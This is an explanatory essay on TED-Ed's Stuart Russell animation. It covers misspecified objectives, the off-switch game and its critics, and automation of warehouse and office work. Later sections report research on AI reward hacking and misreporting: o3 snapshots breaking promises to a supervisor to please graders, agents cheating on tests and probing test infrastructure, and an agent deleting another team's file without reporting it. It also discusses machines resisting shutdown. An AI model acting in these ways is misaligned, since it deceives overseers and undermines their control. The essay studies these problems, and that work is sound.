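# The TED-Ed animation "How will AI change the world?" with Stuart Russell

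## How the video was made and what it says

*How will AI change the world?* is a 5-minute, 56-second animated film in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell explains why a machine with a badly specified goal could do great harm, and how capable machines may affect work. TED-Ed, the part of the conference organisation TED that makes short animated lessons, published it on YouTube on 6 December 2022 (date from TheTVDB's catalogue entry, *How will AI change the world?*, 2022). OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier.

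Russell teaches computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and started its Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a widely used textbook. In 2019 he published *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers, and the film summarizes its main argument in a few minutes. His words in the film come from a World Economic Forum interview. According to the Forum's short biography, *Stuart Russell*, the Royal Society elected him a Fellow in 2025.

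Roughly the first half of the film is about the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to do what people want, including what they did not think to say. The rest is about jobs, dependence on machines and when machines might match people. Russell divided the subject in much the same way in an interview. *Stuart Russell on AI in the news*, a note from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, reports that he separated news stories about jobs and the economy from stories about the research question of how to ensure that very capable machines have values aligned with humanity's.

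### Director, studio and sponsor

Christoph Sarow directed the film with AIM Creative Studios, André Aires wrote the music, and George Zaidan and Russell narrate, according to the credits in TED Tech's *How will AI change the world?*, a podcast edition. Zaidan speaks a short introduction and a few sentences at the end, and everything between is Russell's recorded voice. The animation magazine Stash lists Zaidan as a member of the TED-Ed team and as the writer of the lesson on another AIM Creative film, about capitalism.

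Sarow and the Portugal-based studio had already done similar work. Stash's *AIM Creative Asks “What is a Gig Economy?” for TED-Ed* describes the gig economy film as their third for TED-Ed and the World Economic Forum, with Sarow as illustrator and director and Aires on music and sound. The Forum's *Should you go freelance?* (2022) places an explainer on the gig economy in Economics Explained, a series it made with TED-Ed. AIM Creative also made three films for TED-Ed and the Forethought Foundation on longtermism, the view that people should do more to protect future generations, according to Motionographer's *The Most Important Century*.

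The World Economic Forum probably sponsored the Russell film, but the credit is unconfirmed. A week earlier, TED-Ed had published *How do we create a better economy?* (2022), which also set AIM Creative's animation to excerpts from an existing interview, in that case with the economist Kate Raworth. Its YouTube description credits a collaboration with the Forum. The shorter descriptions of the Russell film at TED Tech and TheTVDB name the director and the studio but no partner. Other evidence points to the Forum: the script comes from a Forum interview, the director and studio had worked for the Forum before, and in the last line Zaidan sends viewers to the Forum's YouTube channel to learn more about economics. That line may also explain why a film with so broad a title spends so much time on work.

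### The film from beginning to end

Zaidan opens by saying that AI will probably change the viewer's life, that people disagree about how, and that Russell will help sort sense from nonsense.

Russell starts with the example of asking someone to fetch you a cup of coffee. You expect them to weigh everything else the two of you care about, not to act as if nothing else in the universe matters and kill everybody else in Starbucks to get the coffee before closing time. He says people instead build AI systems with a fixed objective, which the machine treats as complete and certain, so anything its designers leave out counts for nothing.

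His larger example is ocean acidification. A machine asked to fix it might find a catalytic reaction that works very efficiently but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people would die "fairly slowly and unpleasantly" over several hours. If the designer rewrites the objective to protect the oxygen, a side effect of the reaction poisons the fish. The designer can add the fish to the objective, but then has to consider the seaweed too, and Russell doesn't present the list as complete.

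People do not need such lists from one another, he argues, because they often know they do not know everything the other person cares about. Someone you send for coffee at the Hotel George V in Paris, on finding that a cup costs 13 euros, may well come back and ask whether you are sure or whether the place next door would do. A house painter asks before taking off the drainpipes. People do not think of this as a sophisticated ability, but Russell says AI systems lack it because their designers have to give them the full objective at the start.

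Russell's remedy is to build machines that are unsure what the objective is. Such a machine would ask permission before getting rid of the oxygen. He says that "control over the AI system comes from the machine's uncertainty" about the true objective, and that a machine certain of its objective behaves like a psychopath. He thinks the same is true of humans. The argument takes up less than half the film and includes no mathematics.

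He then asks what general-purpose AI will do to the economy. Aristotle, he says, saw that nobody would need workers if looms could weave and plectrums could pluck the lyre by themselves, and John Maynard Keynes called this technological unemployment in 1930. Russell's modern example is the e-commerce warehouse, which he calls half automated. A robot fetches the shelving unit that holds the product, and a human picks the product off the shelf because that is still too hard for the robot. He says a robot that could pick almost any object would remove three or four million jobs "at a stroke".

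Russell then turns from job losses to the loss of knowledge. He refers to an E. M. Forster story in which everyone depends entirely on machines, which he does not name in the film but Colin Marshall's article at Open Culture identifies as "The Machine Stops", from 1909. Russell takes its lesson to be that people who hand the running of their civilisation to machines lose the incentive to understand it or to teach the next generation to do so. He sees the Pixar film *WALL-E* as a modern version. Although books can hold much of a civilisation, they cannot run it, so every generation has had to teach the next. He estimates that this adds up to about a trillion person-years of teaching and learning across tens of thousands of generations. He asks what happens if that chain breaks, but gives no answer.

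The last topic is when general-purpose AI will arrive. Russell expects the range of tasks that machines can do to widen, with no single day of arrival. He says most experts think general-purpose AI is very likely by the end of the century, with a median guess around 2045. He is "a little more on the conservative side", and he likes the answer of John McCarthy, a founder of the field, who said it was between five and 500 years away and thought it would take several Einsteins. Zaidan then asks whether the economy can keep growing in the meantime and points viewers to the Raworth film.

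### The conversation behind it

Zaidan describes Russell's part as excerpts from a World Economic Forum interview but does not say which one. The most likely source is the video interview that the Forum published in June 2022 in its Experts Explain series, with a transcript in its article *What is AI?*. That interview includes the Starbucks coffee, the oceans, Aristotle, Keynes and the 2045 median, nearly word for word, but not the 13-euro coffee, the drainpipes, the warehouses, Forster, *WALL-E* or McCarthy. The published version therefore cannot be the whole source.

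The missing passages are all in a podcast, and its transcript on the World Economic Forum's site contains every example in the animation. Robin Pomeroy, host of the Forum's Radio Davos, and Kay Firth-Butterfield, then the Forum's head of AI, talked to Russell over Zoom for the episode. The listing for Radio Davos' *Rise of the machines* (2022) gives its date as 6 January 2022 and its length as 66 minutes. The June interview almost certainly comes from the same conversation, because in it Russell refers to "my book Human Compatible that Kay mentioned". Firth-Butterfield doesn't appear in that interview, but she mentions the book in her introduction to the podcast. The animation TED-Ed published in December 2022 was therefore the third edited version of one conversation, after the podcast and the Experts Explain video.

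This puts Russell's words more than ten months before ChatGPT. Pomeroy tells Russell that he has been listening to his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures, so the recording probably dates from the weeks around the end of that year. Russell's phrase "the way we build AI systems now" refers to that period. Zaidan gives no date, so viewers who came to the film in the first excitement over ChatGPT could easily have missed this. The World Economic Forum interviewed Russell again after the release, for its *Understanding AI Development*. There he talked about large language models and backed a six-month pause in AI development, neither of which the animation mentions.

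The fullest transcript of the animation, GoTranscript's *Stuart Russell on AI's Future*, comes from a commercial transcription service and has errors. Where Russell describes a machine asking permission before removing all the "oxygen" from the atmosphere, the transcript has "opps". The Forum's text is safer to quote where the two overlap, though it too was produced by speech-recognition software. Comparing the two still shows fairly clearly what the editors did.

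The film changes the order of the podcast, in which Russell talks about jobs first, then dates, and gets to the oceans only when Pomeroy brings up the example from one of the Reith Lectures. The film starts with the problem with objectives and ends with the forecast. This is sensible, since it gives newcomers the most important idea first.

The cuts matter more, because they remove Russell's explanation of why an uncertain machine would ask permission. He tells Pomeroy that the machine does not know whether people would like the change, and it wants to avoid doing anything they would dislike. He then takes the extreme case, a machine that accepts being switched off because it wants to avoid whatever is upsetting its owners, even if it cannot tell what that is. He follows this with "in all these senses" and the line about control and uncertainty. The film keeps the phrase but drops both the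 explanation and the switch-off case, so "all these senses" refers to a single example.

The video also leaves out the three principles that sum up Russell's proposal. The first is that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences. By preferences he means a person's ranking of all possible futures, most of which the person could never write down. The second is that the machine starts out not knowing what those preferences are. The third is that it learns about them from human behaviour.

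The film also leaves out the one example of the problem that Russell took from systems already in use. He spends much of the podcast on social media, where algorithms try to maximise clicks. He says the way to do that is to send people material that gradually changes them so that their clicks are easier to get, not simply to show them what they like. He acknowledges that the companies hold the data, that his claim rests partly on mathematical models, and that what outsiders can analyse is suggestive but not conclusive. But most viewers would have encountered these algorithms the same day they watched the film. Without this example, the film's only examples of a machine with a bad objective are the Starbucks killer and the airless planet, both imaginary.

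The film also cuts detail from the economic half. In the podcast, Russell defines general-purpose AI as AI that can do, or very quickly learn to do, any task people do with their intellects, at least as well as they can. The film uses the term three times without explaining it. The "three or four million" is Russell's rough guess in the podcast, introduced with "let's say", at how many people in the world do warehouse picking. The film keeps the number but leaves out this guess, and it shortens "Amazon and other companies" to "companies". The editors left out the economists' reply and Russell's answer to it. Economists argue that when a machine does a job more cheaply, total wealth rises, and with it the demand for other kinds of work. Russell presents this argument fairly but thinks it fails once machines can do everything, and he asks his hosts to imagine that every person on Earth has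 a twin who is willing to work for nothing.

Two of Russell's closing remarks were also cut. In the full transcript that accompanies Pomeroy's *The promises and perils of AI*, Russell compares algorithms to medicines before there were drug regulators, when bad and fake products killed and injured hundreds of thousands of people, and says that algorithms have had "a free pass for far too long". He also says that machines becoming conscious, hating humans and deciding to kill them is "not really on the cards". The second omission is odd because TED-Ed asks in its own blurb for the film whether we are "doomed to a robotic takeover", and its editors could have used Russell's recorded remark to tell viewers which version of that fear to set aside.

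People often describe the film as an explanation of "alignment" or of the King Midas problem, which is getting exactly what one asked for but not what one wanted. The problem is named after the king whose touch turned everything to gold. The description fits the content, though neither Zaidan nor Russell says "alignment" or mentions Midas. Both terms are also absent from the podcast transcript, so the editors did not cut them. TwinMind's machine-made summary of the film, *How will AI change the world?*, covers the same examples in the same order and doesn't mention Midas either. Russell uses the Midas comparison elsewhere, which may be why people associate it with this film. It remains unsettled whether Midas appears in Sarow's drawings or in the material on TED-Ed's lesson page.

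## The danger of a fixed objective and the case for an uncertain machine

The film's first half raises a worry that Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described in *Science* in 1960. He wrote that people who start a machine they cannot easily interfere with had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. He illustrated the danger with old stories, including Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice. In his 2017 TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell quoted Wiener's warning and remarked that King Midas could have said the same. Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and lost his food and his relatives as a result. Russell called this the King Midas problem and gave "the value alignment problem" as its modern name. He had used the comparison again in *Human Compatible* and the 2021 Reith Lectures by the time the Forum interviewed him,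 but the film's narration doesn't include it.

The Midas story fits the film's argument closely. Midas is ruined because he doesn't mention things anyone would take for granted, not because anything malfunctions or anyone wishes him harm. It also matters whether he can take the wish back. In Ovid's version the god lets him wash the gift off in a river, but in Russell's he dies. Russell's remedy is to build machines that let people change their minds.

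### The ocean example, step by step

The film's ocean machine compares plans only by their effect on acidity. Its objective omits oxygen, so a plan that uses up oxygen scores as well as a harmless one, and better if it works slightly faster. Adding oxygen to the objective rules out that plan, but the machine then picks the best remaining one, which poisons the fish. Each fix removes only a failure that somebody has thought of, so the machine can still choose a plan that fails in a way nobody anticipated. A more capable machine searches more widely, so it is more likely to find such a plan.

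Russell thinks even a patient designer could not finish the list, partly because people don't know all their own preferences. In the interview on the World Economic Forum's site, he says he has no idea whether he would like durian, so he cannot tell a machine whether he wants a future in which he eats it every day. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares this problem to economic contracts, which routinely leave things out because a complete contract would be impossible or too costly to write, or because the parties expect to learn more later. Engineers have met the same problem with self-driving cars. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh describes getting stuck behind cars that had stopped to avoid hitting something like a plastic bag in the wind.

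Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the pattern into a theorem. They describe the world by *L* attributes, all of which a person cares about, and give a robot an objective that mentions only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. They assume the following:

- The person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited, so raising some attributes indefinitely means lowering others.
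- The robot pushes its own objective as high as it will go.
- For any level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one attribute missing from the objective can fall very low.

If an attribute missing from the objective can fall far enough, the robot will eventually push the person's utility below any given level, however low, whichever attributes the designer included. As long as a missing attribute is above its minimum, the robot can lower it a little and use the freed resources for something in its objective.

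Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The person's utility is the sum of the four. No attribute can go below zero, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. Suppose each starts at 5, which gives the highest possible utility, 20. A robot whose objective includes only the first two raises each of them to about 7.1 and lets the other two fall to zero. Its score rises from 10 to about 14.1, while the person's utility falls from 20 to about 14.1.

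This is good support for Russell, with some limits. The theorem describes where optimisation ends, and in the paper's plots utility rises for a while before it drops. The theorem also assumes that everything competes for the same resources, which may not be true of seaweed and acidity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that patching can work if people do it while the robot is running, whereas Russell's designer has to get the list right before the start. For patching to work, the robot must waste nothing, change the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, and not stop them from revising its objective.

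The film's figure for oxygen looks wrong. Oxygen is about 21% of the air, which at sea level gives it a partial pressure of about 0.21 atmospheres. Removing a quarter of it would leave about 0.157 atmospheres, the same as at an altitude of roughly 2,400 metres, which is lower than Bogotá. People near sea level might get headaches and sleep badly, but they would not die within hours. Residents of La Paz, at about 3,600 metres, would be breathing as if at 5,800 metres, higher than any permanent town, and many would be in danger, though probably over days or weeks. Russell hedges with "apparently", and his argument works with any reaction that uses up enough oxygen to kill people, but the one he describes would have to use well over half.

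### The off-switch game

The editors cut Russell's explanation of why an uncertain machine would ask permission. The explanation rests on a small piece of mathematics in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote. In it, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much the action will be worth to a person. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to let it go ahead or press the switch. The robot's payoff is whatever the person gets.

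Suppose the robot's estimate is that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. If the robot first asks a person who judges correctly, the person allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so asking is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 on average. The robot therefore gains an average of 5 by leaving its off switch enabled and letting the person decide.

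| What the robot believes | The person it can ask | Act at once | Switch off | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 or −50, at 0.9 and 0.1 | always right | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| +10 or −50, at 0.9 and 0.1 | wrong 1 time in 10 | 4 | 0 | 7.6 |
| +10 for certain | always right | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| +10 for certain | wrong 1 time in 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general case. If the person judges correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The person's choice gives the robot information about what the person wants, and a rational agent can't be made worse off by information it gives up nothing to get. This result makes precise Russell's line about control coming from uncertainty. The bottom two rows show his psychopath, a robot that is certain the action is worth +10. It gains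 nothing by asking, and once the person sometimes errs, it does better by ignoring them.

The person's judgement matters as much as the robot's doubt. In this example, the uncertain robot keeps asking until the person is wrong about 36% of the time, and beyond that it acts alone. Sometimes people would want this. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where an off switch within the child's reach would be a bad idea. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem relative to circumstances, since people want different shutdown behaviour in different ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a very uncertain robot will always defer and will be too inefficient to be useful. The basic game optimistically assumes that asking has no drawbacks.

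### Objections to the remedy

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, debated this with Russell in a public Facebook thread in 2019. LeCun thought nobody would be foolish enough to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that engineers would add new terms to the objective as problems came up, much as societies add laws. Russell answered that a machine rewarded only for fetching coffee needs no survival instinct to disable a person who might switch it off. LeCun was in effect defending patching, which works as long as the early failures are survivable and the machine lets people make the next patch.

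Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made a deeper objection in *Quanta* in December 2022, the month of the film's release. She doubted that a machine could be far more intelligent than people and still pursue a goal with no grasp of its human context, because in people intelligence is bound up with values and social life. Language models have since made her objection look partly right, since their answers can reflect the fact that people need oxygen. Russell's side can reply that understanding what somebody meant is different from acting on it, and that the off-switch game concerns what a machine gains by acting, not what it understands.

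Other critics agree with Russell about the problem but doubt his solution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called his version of this objection the problem of fully updated deference. He argued that a machine defers to people because it expects to learn from them, so once it has learned all it can, it has no more reason to defer. This is the case in the third row of the table, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues already partly concede the point. They reply that a machine that really knew a person's utility would do what the person wanted anyway, and that the person might still know some fact about the world that the machine lacks.

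*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) points out that this answer fails if the machine is confident and wrong. Suppose the programmers' model leaves out the −50 case. The machine is then certain of +10, and no evidence can change that, because the omitted case has a probability of zero and stays there. When the person reaches for the switch, the only explanation the model allows is that the person is making a mistake. Carey would rather have machines that obey shutdown commands as long as one small, verified component works, even if the rest of the model is faulty. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a preference-learning machine will accept shutdown under four conditions. One is that people never ask for shutdown when it isn't needed, which real people will not reliably manage. Another is that the machine knows what they have observed.

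The most serious objection seems to be that Russell's approach still requires designers to write down how behaviour reveals what people want, and a mistake there can again produce a machine that is certain of its objective. The approach is an improvement only if this is easier than writing down what people want, or if mistakes in it do less harm. The off-switch game cannot settle that because it assumes that the machine's model of behaviour is correct.

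Researchers have also had trouble making such machines at a useful scale. Russell's general version of the game is the assistance game, in which a person and a machine share one payoff and only the person knows what it is. Until recently, researchers had solved it only in simple settings. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which Russell co-wrote, applies it to a building game based on Minecraft with about 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. The assistant watches a player begin to build, works out what the structure might be and helps. According to the paper's abstract, it did better in tests with simulated players than assistants that learned by imitation or ordinary reinforcement learning. This is progress on a problem many people thought intractable, but building a house in Minecraft is much simpler than a real-world task involving the oceans. Describing this line of work in July 2024, Russell said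 the field was not ready to tell people to throw away ChatGPT and buy one of these instead.

### Language models and training by reward

The film's claim that designers must specify everything in the objective was already too strong when TED-Ed published it. OpenAI had trained the model behind ChatGPT to predict text and then adjusted it towards answers that human raters preferred, without anyone writing out a full list of the values its answers should reflect.

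Russell has revised his diagnosis for language models, though he has kept the remedy. In his May 2023 slides, *Safe AI*, Russell (2023) described language models as circuits that imitate human language, noted that the humans who produced the language had goals, and asked whether the models form internal goals too. That month he told CNN (2023) that nobody knew. A year later, in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) was more definite. He said that language models "are not optimizing a fixed objective" and that this made things worse. He argued that a system that learns to imitate people is likely to pick up their goals and pursue them for itself, when it was meant to help people achieve theirs. His example was chatbots that tried to persuade users to marry them, "a perfectly normal human goal, but a perfectly deviant machine goal".

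The film also implies that AI systems don't stop to check, though current ones sometimes do. Cosmic JS, a software vendor, reports figures from Anthropic's 2026 study of its coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex goals, the agent asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns, while people interrupted it in 7.1%. The sample was 500,000 interactive sessions, according to a caption that MarketNews reprinted. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls are to do with software engineering* adds that the agent asked about twice as many questions on complex tasks as on simple ones, which is how an agent should behave under Russell's theory.

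These figures cover one company's product, and they don't show whether the agent asked at the right moments or whether it is uncertain in Russell's sense, since a model may ask because training rewarded asking. Some checking also comes from the software around the model. The AI Agent Index's entry for *Claude Code* lists it as needing permission to run commands or edit files, which users can turn off. Users do this more as they gain experience. CFA UK's summary of the same study reports full automatic approval in roughly 20% of new users' sessions and over 40% of experienced users'.

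Things still go wrong with AI agents. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, and a classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness. The complaints are unverified, and they can't show how often agents go wrong because there is no count of the sessions that went well.

Meanwhile, fixed objectives have returned in the way AI models are trained. In September 2024, two months after Russell's talk, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length. In this training, a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the training strengthens whatever scored well. The grader's score is a partial objective, much like the ocean machine's. A model might learn to do the task or to do whatever the grader rewards, and as long as both lead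 to the same behavior, nobody can tell from watching the model which it has learned.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell whether a model is trying to please its grader or its users. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader likes one style of code and users like the opposite style, while the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If both copies write in the style their grader is said to like, the model is tracking the grader. The researchers used training to instill these beliefs because a capable model might disbelieve a statement in the prompt and treat it as a test. They first checked the method on models they had deliberately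 trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The starkest result came from a test of honesty, in which the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. Sometimes the model broke the promise even after acknowledging in its written reasoning that its developers wanted honesty. That is hard to reconcile with the hope that a machine that understands us will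 do as we wish. But OpenAI did not release these models, and the paper's claims cover only the tasks tested.

Finished models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to show the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, which could replace the ocean example in a new edition of the film, an agent told to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

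A spread that wide suggests that the danger depends heavily on how a company trains its models, which the film doesn't mention because it treats AI in general. Adding prohibitions to the instructions helps less. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) told 22 models not to cheat on a set of cybersecurity tasks, and in the strictest version listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's own infrastructure, and four models cheated more often with the instructions than without them. Russell describes a similar problem in the film, where a designer tells a machine to preserve the oxygen and it poisons the fish instead.

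Even the low scores call for some caution, because a model that seeks reward has an incentive to behave well on a test it recognises. Højmark and colleagues print a transcript in which a model sides with the users because it expects graders to reward that, though they admit they picked the transcript for effect.

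## Work, dependence on machines and the arrival of general-purpose AI

Solving the alignment problem would not settle the questions in the film's second half. A machine that does exactly what its owner wants can still put other people out of work or leave its owner unable to manage without it.

### From Aristotle to the warehouse

Russell's oldest source is Book I of Aristotle's *Politics*. Aristotle writes that if every tool could do its job on command, "the shuttle would then weave, and the lyre play of itself", and architects would not need servants, nor masters slaves. He was explaining why masters kept slaves, whom he classed as living tools. Russell's paraphrase, that nobody would need workers, makes the passage sound like a forecast. Aristotle took his self-moving tools from stories, including one in which the tripods of Vulcan walked by themselves into the assembly of the gods. Amazon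 has since named its newest picking robot Vulcan.

The film takes little from Keynes except the phrase "technological unemployment". In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) defined this as what happens when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment", which the film leaves out. He expected living standards in the richer countries to rise four- to eightfold in a century, with perhaps a fifteen-hour week to share out the remaining work. He dreaded the leisure this would bring, because he thought people had been trained too long to strive and not to enjoy. British and American incomes have grown roughly as he predicted, but the working week is still much longer than fifteen hours.

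Russell's modern example, the half-automated warehouse, goes back to 2012, when Amazon bought the robotics company Kiva. Kiva's low robots slide under a shelving unit, lift it and carry it to a worker. The design avoids the hard part, which is holding individual items such as a book or a shampoo bottle.

Russell's guess that three or four million people pick items in warehouses is plausible for the whole world. The US government counts nearly three million stockers and order fillers, though this includes people who fill supermarket shelves. His claim that a robot could eliminate these jobs "at a stroke" is harder to defend. A picking robot could quickly replace a person only where other robots already bring the shelves, and in many warehouses people still walk the aisles.

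### What picking robots can do

Amazon now has more than a million robots, but only a few thousand are arms that can grasp things, according to the Chinese robotics newsletter 具身志 (2026), in *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题*. The article draws on an interview that Amazon's head of robotics gave to Ars Technica in October 2026. It also gives figures for Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch that reaches into the highest and lowest shelves so that workers do not have to climb or stoop. Between January and March 2025, Vulcan attempted 5,157 picks and succeeded in 4,690, or 90.9%. It passed about 19.4% of requests to people without attempting them, because it could not plan a way to get the item out. If every other request led to one attempt, Vulcan completed about 73% of all requests.

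Even with a success rate of nine in ten, the failures are disruptive. When Vulcan fails, the whole shelf has to make another trip to a human. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) notes that a dropped item may need a person to remove it or may get in the way of nearby robots, and that picking up two items at once causes errors later in the process. Putting items away is difficult too. In *Stow* (2025), human observers labelled 100,000 attempts by a robot to put items into fabric shelves in a large warehouse. The robot did well when it placed an item in free space and worse when it had to push other things aside.

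Progress on parcels looks steadier. Amazon's Robin arms lift packages off a conveyor with suction cups, which is easier than finding one item in a crowded bin. A learned model raised their success rate from 92.28% to 93.73%, which InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026) equates to about 16,500 fewer failures over more than a million picks. In *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025) cut failures by a further 20% against a simpler method, over two million picks in test cells.

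Blue Jay, a set of coordinated arms that Amazon tested in South Carolina, was probably the closest thing to Russell's robot that picks "pretty much any object". In *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*, published on Amazon's site, Greenawalt (2025) wrote that it could already handle about 75% of the types of item the company stores. According to a note added to the page in February 2026, Amazon no longer uses Blue Jay but has kept the underlying technology. The company is still pursuing picking robots, and plans to more than double its number of arms in 2026 and to expand Vulcan in 2027.

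### Jobs that nobody fills

In October 2025 the New York Times reported on leaked Amazon documents about automation. According to Fortune's (2025) summary, robots would let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the US by 2027, about 13% of its workforce there, and save about 30 cents on each item. Shibu (2025), in *Amazon Aims to Replace 600,000 Future Hires With Robots*, puts the longer-term figure at 600,000 by 2033. The model was a site in Shreveport, Louisiana, where Amazon says robots cut the workforce by roughly 25% compared with a site without them. Outlook Business reports that executives hoped to use similar designs at about 40 sites by the end of 2027.

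According to Chain Store Age, Amazon replied that the documents reflected one team's perspective, not its overall hiring strategy, and pointed to its plan to hire 250,000 seasonal workers. *Amazon is planning its biggest-ever hiring plan for Christmas 2026 workers* (Hale, 2026) reports that a year later the company announced its largest Christmas hiring yet. Seasonal jobs are weak evidence either way, since a company can hire more people for December while needing fewer for each parcel. *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (Stenlund, 2026) describes a warehouse in Tracy, California, where hundreds of robots work and the remaining jobs involve more monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting. So far the picking robot has not caused mass layoffs. If the leaked plan is accurate, it will mainly affect people who would otherwise have been hired, and they are hard to count.

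The same thing may be happening in offices, which the film doesn't mention. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two American groups that work on employment. The US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the shortfall comes from employers not hiring people rather than laying them off.

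AI is a possible cause, but the researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The 1.5 million figure depends on the trend line continuing, so the fall of 700,000 is more reliable. Job advertisements offer the best clue that AI matters. In industries that use AI heavily, the share of entry-level postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while across the broader economy it hardly changed. This suggests AI has had an effect, but the industries that use it most may also be the ones that overhired in the pandemic.

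On the World Economic Forum podcast, Russell said that machine vision, which includes the warehouse robot, could affect 500 million jobs, and that language understanding could later affect another 500 million. Instead, language understanding came first. By late 2026, AI could write much of a company's software but still had trouble getting a bottle out of a crowded bin.

The 4.4 million new jobs elsewhere are what economists would expect from the compensating effects Russell described to the Forum, in which cheaper production raises total wealth and therefore demand for other work. But there is no evidence that wealth from AI funded those jobs or that the missing office workers took them. Short of full automation, Russell's main worry about these effects is retraining. He said it would not be easy to turn someone who had driven a truck for 25 years into a carer for the elderly.

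*Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the US could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces, but that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation. Only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of the growing jobs require some credential. These projections cover only ten years, so they can't answer Russell's question about a world in which machines do everything.

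Russell hopes that people in that world will do work that depends on knowing what it is like to be human, such as teaching, coaching and care. He said that people pay a babysitter $5 an hour and an orthopaedic surgeon $5,000 because the surgeon knows how to mend a leg, while nobody knows much about how to make a child's life go well. He wanted a new science of such things. Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on the economy, makes a more immediate proposal in an essay quoted by Irwin and Brown, to spend the gains from AI on jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

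### Forster, *WALL-E* and the chain of teaching

The Burning Glass report warns that if AI does routine tasks, young workers may not get the experience they need to advance. Russell's argument about dependence is a much larger version of this worry.

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", people live alone in underground cells, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation by screen. Vashti, who lectures on music, is content with this. Her son Kuno has climbed to the surface without permission and tells her that the Machine is failing. The repair system breaks down, people get used to bad air and spoiled food, and finally everything stops and they die. People in the story still work, and some tend the Machine, but each of these knows only a small part of it, and "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole". This danger is slightly different from the one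 Russell describes, since a civilisation can lose its overall understanding while everyone in it is still learning a trade.

*WALL-E* (2008) is more hopeful. Its humans have spent 700 years on a starship, growing fat in hovering chairs while an autopilot runs the ship. Yet the captain learns about Earth by asking the computer, then stands up and switches the autopilot off. Russell cites the film for its enfeebled passengers, but its ending suggests that people could relearn what they had lost if the records survived and somebody became curious. His interviewer, Robin Pomeroy, made a similar point, saying that anyone can now read Shakespeare or learn the piano without leaving home. Russell joked that the young had never heard of Shakespeare but could name every character in their video games. His reply shows that he worries more about people's incentive to learn than their access to knowledge.

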